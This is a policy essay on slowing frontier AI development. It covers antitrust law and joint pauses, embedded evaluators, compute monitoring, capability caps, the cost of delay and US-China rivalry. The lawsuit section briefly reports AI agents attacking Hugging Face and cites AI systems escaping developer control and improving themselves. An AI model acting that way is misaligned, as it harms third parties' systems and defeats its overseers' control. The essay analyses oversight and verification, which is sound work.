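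The details of Amodei's proposed law mostly count against the suspicion that he wants protection from competitors. The law would apply only near the frontier, whereas a company seeking protection would probably want expensive rules that applied to everyone, including small firms. Such a company would also want a single federal standard and immunity from lawsuits if it complied, and Amodei opposes both. A waiting period could even help followers, since a company well behind could use its best model immediately while the leaders waited.

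The suspicion is more reasonable about companies close to catching up. Anthropic and OpenAI can pay for audits and evaluators, and cover months of delay, from their existing revenue. A new company would face the same costs as soon as it approached the frontier, possibly before it had many customers. Public funding for evaluators and auditors would remove part of that disadvantage without weakening the rules.

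## Making an agreement to slow down lawful and checkable

American antitrust law may forbid companies to agree on a common limit to the pace of AI development, even if they sincerely want one. Companies also can't easily tell whether others are keeping to such a limit. Close monitoring would help, but it can increase the legal risk because it makes the agreement easy to prove in court.

### What an agreement needs

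Askell and colleagues treated careless AI development as a collective action problem. Companies would all be better off if they all took care, but each expects to gain by cutting corners. When they all cut corners, their positions in the race stay roughly the same and their products are more dangerous.

The public sometimes benefits when companies fail to cooperate. In a price war, every seller would prefer that they all kept prices high, and customers gain because they don't. Antitrust law protects that kind of competition. But the public loses when companies fail to cooperate on pollution, and Askell and colleagues put a race to the bottom on AI safety in the same category. They added that companies could cooperate on safety and still compete on research. That doesn't apply to an agreement to slow down, which limits competition in research.

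Cooperation is more likely, they argued, if companies trust each other, gain a lot when everyone cooperates and lose a lot when nobody does. It also helps if a company loses little when a rival cheats and the rival gains little by cheating. Checks can improve these last two conditions. In the earlier example of two companies choosing whether to slow down or race, a company had to be more than two-thirds sure that its rival would slow down. If checks exposed cheating early enough to raise the payoff for slowing down alone from 0 to 1, that threshold would fall to one-half. If they also cut the payoff for cheating from 3 to 2, it would fall to one-third.

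When Anthropic raised the idea of a joint pause in June 2026, it acknowledged that checks alone would not be enough. Felstead quotes its view that a credible pause must also specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates".

### The antitrust obstacle

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds as illegal per se, without considering the companies' reasons. Agreements to limit output are usually in this group, along with price fixing. Felstead warns that a joint pause could also be illegal per se, since the companies would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

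A court might still make an exception to the per se rule. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, notes that judges sometimes avoid it when they have little experience with a type of arrangement, or when an industry could not offer its product without some agreement. Sports teams, for example, have to agree on the rules of the game. AI companies could reasonably argue that no court has seen anything like a safety pause, but they would have more trouble arguing that AI products could not exist without one.

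Even under the rule of reason, a safety defence could fail. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous engineering. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", because Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public.

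Felstead thinks courts might be more lenient about AI because the risks are catastrophic and mostly fall on people who are not the companies' customers. The second reason helps only a little, since a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer. The scale of the possible harm is probably the better argument.

A company's lawyers also have to consider the cost of losing, because successful plaintiffs can collect three times their damages. If a court found that an unlawful six-month slowdown had cost each of 20 million subscribers $5 a month, the damages would be $600 million and the companies would have to pay $1.8 billion.

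### A pause that starts with a failed test

In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme that would give a pause a definite trigger and a definite end. Felstead summarises its five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and deploying similar models, and does not publish related research.
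3. Other developers receive notice of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. During the pause, researchers analyse the dangerous capability and put safeguards in place.
5. Developers resume only when they reach certain safety thresholds.

The scheme needs an adjudicator mainly to decide which models count as "similar", since a company with a rival model would have a strong interest in arguing that its model was different. Someone would also have to decide whether every company could resume once one had found a safeguard, or whether each had to show that the safeguard worked on its own model.

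Alaga and Schuett described four versions, and the legal risk depends on which one companies choose.

| Version | What companies commit to | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nothing; each decides for itself under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | A contract to arrange tests, notify each other of failures and pause | High, because a court could find it illegal per se |
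| Mutual auditor | Separate contracts with one auditor, whose report of a failure at any company triggers pauses at all of them | Easier to defend, but one company's failure still limits another's output |
| Legal requirement | Obeying a law that requires pauses | Little or none |

For a pause agreement they set up themselves to work, companies need to make firm commitments, notify each other of failures, verify compliance and punish anyone who breaks the deal. Felstead points out that these features would also prove to a court that an agreement existed and what its terms were. A company that voluntarily pauses alone avoids this problem, but he agrees with Anthropic that this would achieve little.

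Companies may be able to coordinate lawfully without a contract. Felstead notes that courts have refused to treat tacit coordination as a violation of section 1 when competitors only watch and respond to each other. The firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* can keep pacing in this way, without signing anything, as long as each can see what the other is doing. Published reports on each company's speed could therefore help companies hold back lawfully. But a company that announces it will slow down if its rivals do comes close to offering them an agreement.

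A lawsuit may soon test how closely AI companies can coordinate a slowdown without breaking the law. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that four subscribers to AI services sued the companies on 18 September, on behalf of paying users nationwide. They claim that the companies agreed to slow down mainly on 12 September, when Amodei published his first essay on pacing and Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly supported it. They also cite the July statement by AI company employees. They argue that slower progress makes a subscription less valuable.

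Public support for an essay is weak evidence of an agreement, because it commits nobody to a particular limit or date. The plaintiffs also accept that each company may slow down on its own, and that companies may ask the government for regulation or an exemption. But even a weak lawsuit is expensive to defend, and it gives company lawyers a reason to advise against anything more specific.

### Ways to make it lawful

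A law requiring companies to stop at certain capability thresholds would largely remove the problem, because the companies would be obeying the law rather than conspiring with each other. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution, though in June he considered it the least likely in the near term. The law Amodei outlined in November would work this way.

Congress could also protect voluntary agreements. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) suggests amending the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. The act guarantees that courts will judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason, and it can limit damages to the actual loss, which in the example above would reduce them from $1.8 billion to $600 million. It excludes agreements that restrict output, so Congress would have to add an exception for restrictions that demonstrably reduce risk.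 Felstead would make this exception temporary and open to review. Another model is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts companies from antitrust law when they share information about cyber threats. A similar exemption for AI would let companies warn each other about a dangerous capability, but it would not let them agree to pause.

Regulators could act faster than Congress. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chair, voted against the withdrawal. According to DLA Piper's *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor collaboration guidelines* (2026), the two agencies opened an inquiry on 23 February into replacing them. In May, the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, urged the agencies to cover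 AI safety and security in the new guidelines. Companies can also ask the Department of Justice for a business review letter, which gives the department's view of a specific plan.

Officials have shown little sympathy since Amodei asked in September for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption, according to Huamani. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that want both more regulation and antitrust exemptions. The Trump administration dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. But some senators had tried earlier in the year to include a narrow exemption in the annual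 defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026).

Guidance would be easier to get than a new law but would protect companies less. Companies would know what federal agencies intend to do, but state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still sue. This is a serious gap, because private plaintiffs bring most antitrust cases. And if the agencies merely promised to apply the rule of reason, companies would still have to overcome the *Professional Engineers* decision.

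### What evaluators inside a company can check

Someone would still need to check compliance with a legal limit on speed. The most developed method so far is to embed outside evaluators in companies, which two companies have begun to do. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

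OpenAI followed in November with agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which it described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays in publication.

Someone with this kind of access can learn things that outsiders cannot see. For example, METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. An evaluator might also be able to check whether researchers had used a new model before a waiting period ended, or whether a company had quietly resumed a training run. The evaluators at OpenAI could do this only if their agreed scope included it.

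Rivals mainly need to know whether a company is keeping to the limit, so an agreement should let the company redact trade secrets from an evaluator's report, but never the conclusion about compliance.

Delays in publishing violations are harder to accept. By the arithmetic in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, if a firm secretly works at full speed while its rival works at half speed, a three-month delay would add a month and a half of full-speed work to the firm's lead. An agreement could avoid this by letting evaluators report violations immediately and publish the full explanation later.

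Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. But bank examiners work for a regulator that can demand documents and impose penalties, while METR works inside Anthropic only because Anthropic invited it. Amodei's proposed law would require every frontier developer to admit evaluators, which would make the evaluators less dependent on the companies they assess.

Because METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, it could become something like Alaga and Schuett's mutual auditor. If each company also promised to pause whenever METR reported a failed test at the other, they would be adopting the third version of the scheme, along with its legal risk. The risk is probably much smaller as long as METR only observes and publishes.

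### What chips and electricity would reveal

An embedded evaluator could miss a training run that the company carried out elsewhere. Monitoring compute could help because even a secret project needs a lot of processors and electricity, as Hibbard pointed out in 2017.

Advanced chips are also relatively easy to trace because so few companies can make them. Felstead notes that the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company has a "near monopoly" over advanced semiconductors, and that ASML has a "near-total monopoly" over the extreme ultraviolet lithography used to make them. He raises this as a concern about competition, but it makes verification easier. Governments could require a few firms to report where their chips went, then send inspectors to check that the chips were still there.

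The chip count would have to be very accurate. If a company had a million chips and inspectors could count them only to within 5 percent, it could hide 50,000. Inspectors would also need to trace chips that companies rented or resold, and chips sold before reporting began.

A bigger limitation is that counting chips does not show what they are used for. If labs moved chips from capability research to serving customers, as they would under a common rule in Gan's model, their electricity use could stay about the same. Inspectors would therefore need records of which jobs ran on which chips. These records might reveal one huge training run fairly clearly, but would be less useful for spotting thousands of small experiments that looked like ordinary work.

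A waiting period would be especially hard to check this way. A researcher who asks the newest model how to train its successor uses the same chips as a customer who asks it to fix a program. Someone has to read the company's internal records to tell the two apart. Lifland's preferred measure, a cap on the compute that companies use for AI research, has a similar problem because inspectors would have to separate research from other uses.

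Better algorithms would also weaken a fixed compute limit. Suppose the compute needed for a given level of capability halved every year. After three years, a company could stay within the limit and train a model that would originally have required eight times the limit. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit, or test the models as well.

Monitoring compute is best suited to enforcing a ban on very large training runs and finding data centres that companies have not declared. Embedded evaluators are better placed to check what happens inside declared data centres. Neither method would reliably catch a company that used a stolen model or learned a rival's methods by hiring its staff. Governments might also refuse to let foreign inspectors into their data centres.

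### The risk of collusion and the cost of refusing an exemption

Opponents of an exemption worry that companies would use it to protect their profits. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse". Companies that could lawfully discuss how fast to release models might also coordinate prices, delay products that customers want or set safety standards that only they could afford to meet. This is a realistic concern when a few companies already lead the industry.

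The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a politically mixed group of antitrust experts whether agreements to slow AI needed special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another preferred direct regulation of AI, saying the major developers had shown they lacked the right incentives. A third feared that once regulators accepted safety as an excuse for reducing competition, they would have to consider many other social goals too.

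The International Center for Law & Economics, which supports more protection, argues that the main harm from legal uncertainty is that companies narrow, delay or abandon collaborations. This is plausible but hard to measure. As a possible example, Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may explain why OpenAI and Anthropic used only models that were already public when they tested each other's models in 2025. They may equally have wanted to keep their unreleased models secret from a competitor.

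The lack of an antitrust exemption seems to hinder ordinary safety work only a little. The lawyer Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room to work together than the debate suggests. Altman also said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before starting such work. Six large companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members share some safety information. Embedded evaluators have also started work under existing law.

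An agreement on speed is the most useful agreement companies could make, but also the most likely to be illegal. A legal requirement is the better solution because it would bind companies that refused to join a voluntary deal, and officials would set the limit instead of the companies that profit from it. Companies could still lobby for a limit that suited them, but they would have to do so openly and could not settle it among themselves.

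If Congress took too long, a narrow temporary exemption would be a reasonable substitute. It could cover only pauses that began with a test by an independent evaluator, require the companies to publish their agreement, and exclude discussion of prices or customers. It could also expire after a fixed period unless regulators renewed it, which would give competitors and customers a chance to object before a safety measure became a permanent cartel.

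## Limits imposed on purpose, and what delay costs

A capability limit forbids companies to develop AI past a threshold until something specific has changed, whereas pacing only slows them down. A law that sets such a limit has to define the threshold. Campaigners and researchers have proposed limits on superintelligence itself, on training compute, and on certain combinations of abilities, but developers could get around each of these. A limit that worked would also delay whatever good the forbidden systems could do.

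### Where to draw the line

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that it can be developed safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supports doing so. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also named former Trump adviser Steve Bannon as a supporter. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. By July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures.

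Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports that in the institute's own polling, 64 percent of people agreed with the statement and 5 percent supported the status quo. That suggests a ban could be popular, though people can agree with a statement in a poll without having to consider what they would give up under a ban.

The preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This would be a poor legal threshold. A company cannot be sure what a model will be able to do before training it, and AI's abilities are very uneven, so a model that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis may still fall short of an ordinary employee. A company could claim to be below the threshold by pointing to some task that people still did better, even as its models took over AI research. An enforceable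 ban would have to forbid something that inspectors can measure and that comes before superintelligence.

Proposals to limit AI development usually target compute because advanced chips are relatively easy to trace. Draft treaties would cap the number of calculations a developer may use to train a model. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) mentions a draft by Scher and colleagues that aims simply to halt progress and assumes that both the United States and China will join.

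Better algorithms could quickly make a fixed cap on compute less effective. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of a paused leader's compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would catch up in about four and a half. The estimate's 95 percent range is 5 to 14 months, so the larger project could take between 17 months and almost four years. A halt would probably slow algorithmic progress, since researchers need compute for their experiments, but AI that does research could speed it up.

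To keep the cap equally strict, regulators would have to halve it every eight months, so after four years it would be 1/64 of its original level. Eventually it would forbid training runs that universities and small firms can do on ordinary equipment, and inspectors would have far more sites to watch. A cap on training also doesn't limit the compute a model uses to answer questions, which has been an important source of recent gains.

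Carlsmith describes a 2025 proposal by Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, that developers give up systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous all at once, and build "tool AI" instead. The proposal would allow a program that only designs proteins, and also a general chatbot that only answers questions. Aguirre hopes that tools like these can provide much of what people want from AI.

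Autonomy is probably the weakest part of this line, because users can add it after training. A short program that feeds a model's answers back to it as new instructions can turn a chatbot into an agent. Companies also have a strong commercial reason to sell agents that finish a job without supervision. Aguirre suggests technical controls such as chips that reveal their location, connect only to approved chips and meter how much a model runs. These would help enforce limits on compute, but it is hard to tell an autonomous agent from a busy chatbot by metering alone. Carlsmith expects that we would lose more by giving up the combination than Aguirre hopes.

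### The lawsuit to halt frontier development

Four American nonprofits want a court to limit AI development without waiting for Congress or a treaty. Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Irreplaceable Education Fund sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November 2026. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), the nonprofits want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying more capable systems, and to stop AI from autonomously conducting or directing research into such systems.

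The plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful and unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices the plaintiffs call unlawful, including recursive self-improvement, the development of general AI or superintelligence, and the deployment of systems that can escape their developers' control. The plaintiffs also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance by endangering public health and interfering with other people's computer systems. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) adds that the groups say they had to divert resources from other work. They probably included this because private plaintiffs under this law must show that they themselves lost something.

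The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites both past incidents and the companies' own warnings. It opens with the July attack on Hugging Face by hundreds of OpenAI's agents, and it quotes Amodei's estimate of a one-in-four chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly".

The incidents are the stronger part of the case because they have already happened, but they more naturally support an order to secure test environments than one to stop building models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI under the same law, focuses on that narrower failure. It alleges that the company used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous.

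Other states have asked for conditions on development. In September, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. In October, eight states sued for an order that would include a ban on self-improving models unless OpenAI could ensure they were aligned with human values, as Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports. Florida's motion was still pending in mid-November, and no court had ruled in the nonprofits' case.

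Even if the nonprofits won completely, the order would bind only the companies they sued, so a new American developer or a Chinese one could continue. The judge would also need some way to decide whether each new model was "more capable" than the last. Four of the five companies also face the subscribers' antitrust suit, which accuses them of illegally agreeing to slow down. Only Congress could settle the conflict between the two suits with a single national rule.

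### Why time matters even if AI does the safety work

Carlsmith uses "capability restraint" to mean anything that holds back AI development so that safety work can keep up. It may involve one company or many, and it need not be a fixed cap. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote his essay in a personal capacity.

He starts from the idea that developers have to learn how to make each generation of AI safe before they build the next. Human alignment researchers are scarce and slow, so he wants AI to do much of this work. But AI also needs time to do it. If a safety problem would take people ten years and AI can solve it 20 times faster, the work still takes six months. A company that trains the next generation after three months will do so before the problem is solved. AI also speeds up capability research, so faster safety research does not guarantee that safety will catch up.

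Carlsmith complains that many opponents of restraint never address the possibility that humanity might need a slowdown to survive. If they admit this possibility, he writes, their position in that case amounts to "our plan is to die". That is a fair challenge to anyone who rules out restraint in advance. Opponents can answer that restraint might itself cause a disaster, and Carlsmith accepts that both risks matter.

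He would rather have rules that apply at every stage, with a realistic way for developers to earn permission to continue, than one long pause followed by a return to full speed. In a single country, a company could submit its evidence of safety to a neutral regulator, as aircraft makers do. He wants governments to have this option ready even if they do not need it yet.

The length of the delay should depend on how people plan to use it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would use it to make human researchers more intelligent, because they doubt that today's people can solve alignment. Carlsmith expects most versions of this plan to take more than a decade, since scientists would have to develop the methods and then wait for the enhanced people to do the research. He doubts that governments could delay AI development that long, which is another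 reason he would spend the time on AI-assisted alignment research.

### Lives lost while superintelligence waits

About 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases and ageing that superintelligence might cure. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares humanity to a heart patient considering a dangerous operation. The operation might kill the patient, but the disease will be fatal without it. A patient who expects surgeons to improve may reasonably wait, though not too long.

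His simplest calculation assumes that people alive today have an average of 40 years left. After a successful launch, their risk of death would stay at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, launching now increases life expectancy whenever

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x < 97.1 percent.

This compares launching now with never launching. When Bostrom lets people wait while the risk falls, they should accept much less of it. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate now (1/40), m₁ the rate after success (1/1,400), and r the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. People should launch once the risk is no higher than

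(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

Beyond that point, the deaths during another year of waiting outweigh the benefit of another year of safety work. If the risk falls by 10 percent of its current level each year, r is about 0.105 and the threshold is 18.6 percent. Starting from a risk of 20 percent, people should wait eight months. Bostrom gives these waiting times for other cases.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
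|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense only if the starting risk is high and safety work progresses steadily but fairly slowly. If progress is very slow, waiting lowers the risk too little to justify the delay, and if it is very fast, a long wait is unnecessary because the work is soon done.

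In a more detailed version, Bostrom assumes that safety research goes fastest just after general AI becomes available, when researchers can study the real system. He therefore favours moving quickly towards general AI and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This plan is weak because the pause comes when the prize is closest and rivals have the most reason to hurry. Bostrom acknowledges that the leader is currently only a few months ahead.

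The short waits depend heavily on the very large gain in lifespan. If success raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, the risk threshold in the 10 percent case would fall from 18.6 to 6.4 percent, and the eight-month wait would grow to almost 11 years.

They also depend on the current death rate. Carlsmith thinks Bostrom's 2.5 percent a year is too high, because about 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75 percent. Carlsmith's figure seems better for short delays, because people who only grew older while they waited would lose little if superintelligence could restore everyone's youth. With a death rate of 0.75 percent, Bostrom's formula gives a wait of about 11 years instead of eight months. The true wait would be somewhat shorter, because the death rate of people alive today will rise as they age.

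The most important assumption is that only people alive today count. Extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing, and Carlsmith considers ignoring them a glaring moral omission. Bostrom states this restriction openly and does not recommend any particular policy. In a discussion on LessWrong, he said he would not argue that this standpoint was correct, only that it might form part of a better view. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, nevertheless treats the paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent. That seems too harsh for a paper that often favours a pause, but a reader who remembers only the 97 percent could easily read it as a case for acceleration.

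### Growth against extinction

The economist Charles Jones considers wealth instead of lifespan. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), he asks what risk of extinction people should accept if AI would otherwise raise economic growth to 10 percent a year. The answer depends mostly on how quickly extra income loses value as people get richer. With logarithmic utility, where each doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing, people should accept up to about a 33 percent risk. If the value of extra income falls faster, as many economists assume, they should accept 2 percent or less.

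The difference is so large because utility has a ceiling when the benefit of extra income falls faster. Suppose, with invented numbers, that life at today's income is worth 6 units and unlimited wealth would add only 1 more. Accepting a probability x of extinction in exchange for unlimited wealth makes sense only if 7(1 − x) > 6, or x is below about 14 percent. Realistic growth takes time, and incomes would rise somewhat without AI, so the acceptable risk is even lower. Logarithmic utility has no ceiling, so enough growth can justify a very large risk of extinction.

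A short delay would cost less wealth than the growth figures might suggest. If the economy grew by 2 percent during the delay, postponing 10 percent growth by a year would leave people about 7 percent poorer at any later date. But they would still reach every level of income, on average about nine and a half months later.

Jones's results move closer to Bostrom's if AI also lengthens lives. People soon run out of valuable things to buy, but extra years of healthy life may keep most of their value. Bostrom notes that adding lower death rates to Jones's analysis greatly increases the risk people should accept. The case for hurrying is therefore mainly medical, and would be weaker if narrower AI tools could deliver many of the same cures.

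*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the value American policymakers place on a life, around $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the country's yearly output per head. This applies only to spending or delay that actually reduces the risk, but it suggests that people could justify large sacrifices for their own sake, even without counting future generations.

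### When a year's delay is worth its price

Suppose, for illustration, that launching superintelligence today has a 10 percent chance of killing all 8 billion people, and that a successful launch would immediately end deaths from all other causes. If the launch were delayed by a year, 60 million people would die in the meantime.

If people launch today, the expected number of survivors is 90 percent of 8 billion, or 7.2 billion. If a year of safety work first cuts the risk from 10 percent to 9 percent, the expected number is 91 percent of the 7.94 billion people still alive, or about 7.225 billion, so the delay saves 25 million lives on average. But if the work cuts the risk only to 9.5 percent, the delay results in about 14 million fewer survivors on average. The break-even point is a cut of roughly 0.7 percentage points.

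If the risk falls by a tenth of its current level every year, each year of waiting reduces it by less than the year before. In this example, delay is justified for four years but not for a fifth. The assumption that superintelligence would immediately stop all deaths favours an early launch. If it would have prevented only half of that year's deaths, cutting the risk by about 0.3 points would justify the delay.

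For someone who cares mainly about humanity's long-term survival, the main risk of waiting is that something else, such as an engineered pandemic, destroys civilisation first. Carlsmith uses a figure of 0.1 percent a year for this risk, so a year's delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from AI by about 0.1 percentage points. With the same steady progress, the best delay would be about 22 years. He doubts that safety work could keep up such progress for decades, but thinks at least a few years of delay would probably be justified if everyone could coordinate perfectly.

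Both calculations support the modest delays that companies are now discussing, if the companies use the time well. Gould and Bostock expect a 60-day waiting period to delay superintelligence by 126 days. The waiting period would have to cut the risk by only about a quarter of a percentage point to be worthwhile for people alive today.

### What happens when a limit ends

Opponents of a cap also worry about an overhang, a stock of unused chips and better algorithms that builds up during the cap. When the cap ends, developers could use all of it at once. Suppose that over four years algorithms become 64 times as efficient, as they would at the rate Carlsmith cites, and the supply of AI chips quadruples. The first model after the cap could then use 256 times as much effective compute as the last one before it. Bostrom warns that such a jump could be more dangerous than steady progress, partly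 because society would have had no intermediate systems to adapt to. In the worst case, the cap would last until people could build dangerous AI on consumer hardware, which nobody could control.

The danger of the overhang is the speed of the jump, since AI would end up no more capable than it would have been without the cap. Regulators could slow the jump by lifting the cap in stages. Four steps that each allowed four times as much effective compute would cover the same 256-fold increase, with time for tests after every step. Chipmakers might also build fewer chips if developers could not use them for larger models, and a treaty could limit chip production directly. The overhang argument is therefore strongest against a cap that covers only training and ends suddenly.

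Regulators might instead never lift the limit. Bostrom points out that the people in charge could postpone a launch every year because waiting a little longer always seemed safer. The Statement on Superintelligence is open to this problem because it does not specify who would decide that scientists had reached consensus, or how many dissenters would prevent one. Carlsmith supports serious restraint but warns against demanding something like proof of safety, because other risks continue while people wait. Requiring a body to review the evidence regularly and publish its reasons would make an accidental permanent ban less likely.

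### Less careful developers and powerful enforcers

If a limit binds only some developers, the others may shape the future instead. Bostrom warns that forbidden work could move to secret projects, military programmes or less cooperative states. In the 2013 race model, weaker teams take greater risks, so stopping a careful leader could allow a more dangerous team to win.

How much of its lead a developer loses by accepting a limit depends on which rivals can catch up. A leader that pauses only until its closest rival catches up loses its lead but does not fall behind. Because the chip supply chain is concentrated, governments also have some power over developers that refuse to accept limits.

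Rival countries, like rival companies, may prefer to hold back if the other side does too. In an example from Carlsmith, the risk of extinction is 50 percent if you build superintelligence first, 60 percent if your rival does, and 10 percent if you both go slowly. Getting there first reduces the risk if your rival is rushing, but rushing adds 40 percentage points of risk if your rival is holding back, which may easily outweigh the benefits of winning. A country that does not believe in the danger would still race.

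Of the costs of a limit, Carlsmith worries most about the power it could give to whoever enforces it. Within a country, the regulator can stay separate from the companies, just as the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies planes without building any. Rival countries have no neutral authority they both trust. To approve a new model, inspectors might need to see its most valuable secrets, and each side would expect the other's inspectors to pass them on. Governments could avoid the problem by merging their projects, or one country could become strong enough to impose the rules on everyone else. Either way, the enforcer might also control the most powerful AI. Bostrom fears that a strict global regime could eventually become totalitarian.

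An unrestricted race can also concentrate power if one company or government gets far ahead, and a slower pace would give legislatures and courts more time to prepare. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies, requiring transparency and setting expiry dates for their powers. These safeguards would be easier to maintain under a short limit based on counting chips, which he thinks could hold for at least a few years. A ban lasting decades would also have to stop people from improving algorithms, which would require much more intrusive surveillance.

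## Rivalry between states

A limit on American companies alone would leave China free to catch up. Politicians and company leaders often give this as the reason the United States cannot slow AI development. Whether it is a good reason depends on how far ahead American companies are, what the Chinese government wants, and how each government would act if it thought it was losing.

### How fear feeds a race

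The underlying problem is the security dilemma, a term the political scientist John Herz coined in 1950. A state that feels threatened strengthens its forces. Its rival can see the new forces but not the motive, so it prepares for the worst and strengthens its own. The first state takes this as proof that it was right to worry. Both end up spending more without becoming safer, even if neither wanted to attack.

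Another political scientist, Robert Jervis, explained in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when states cannot tell each other's offensive and defensive preparations apart. States mostly cannot tell them apart with AI. For example, a model that finds flaws in a country's own software for engineers to repair can also find flaws in a rival's.

It is less clear whether AI will favour attackers. Some analysts worry that AI could locate the submarines and mobile launchers a country needs to strike back after a nuclear attack (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). James Fearon, who studies the causes of war, argues that countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence. But a government that is only fairly sure Fearon is right may still feel threatened.

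A simplified version of a model by the mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson illustrates how reactions can build on each other. Suppose each of two countries would build *a* units of AI capacity if it had no rival, and adds *k* units for every unit its rival has. They both settle at

a/(1 − k).

Suppose two rival states each build k extra units for every unit the other has. At k = 0.5, each builds twice as much as it would have alone, and at k = 0.8, five times as much. If k is 1 or more, the buildup never levels off. Now suppose companies in one country want one extra unit for purely commercial reasons. At k = 0.8, that country ends up with about 2.8 more units and its rival with about 2.2 more. Nobody has measured k for AI, but the example shows that a commercial boom could start an escalation without any change in either government's intentions.

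AI differs from weapons in that companies would build data centres even if the United States and China were allies. A build-up therefore reveals little about what a government is planning, and stopping it would cost far more than giving up missiles. Private companies also do most of the building. A president can promise to scrap the country's own missiles, but needs a law or the companies' consent to promise that they will train smaller models. Those companies may benefit from the rivalry, because they can use fear of China to argue against regulation.

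AI is also harder to limit by treaty than nuclear weapons. Governments can agree on a maximum number of warheads, but Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is hard to count and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. The race also has no clear end, so a country may not know when it has won or how close its rival is to winning, and it may never feel safe enough to stop.

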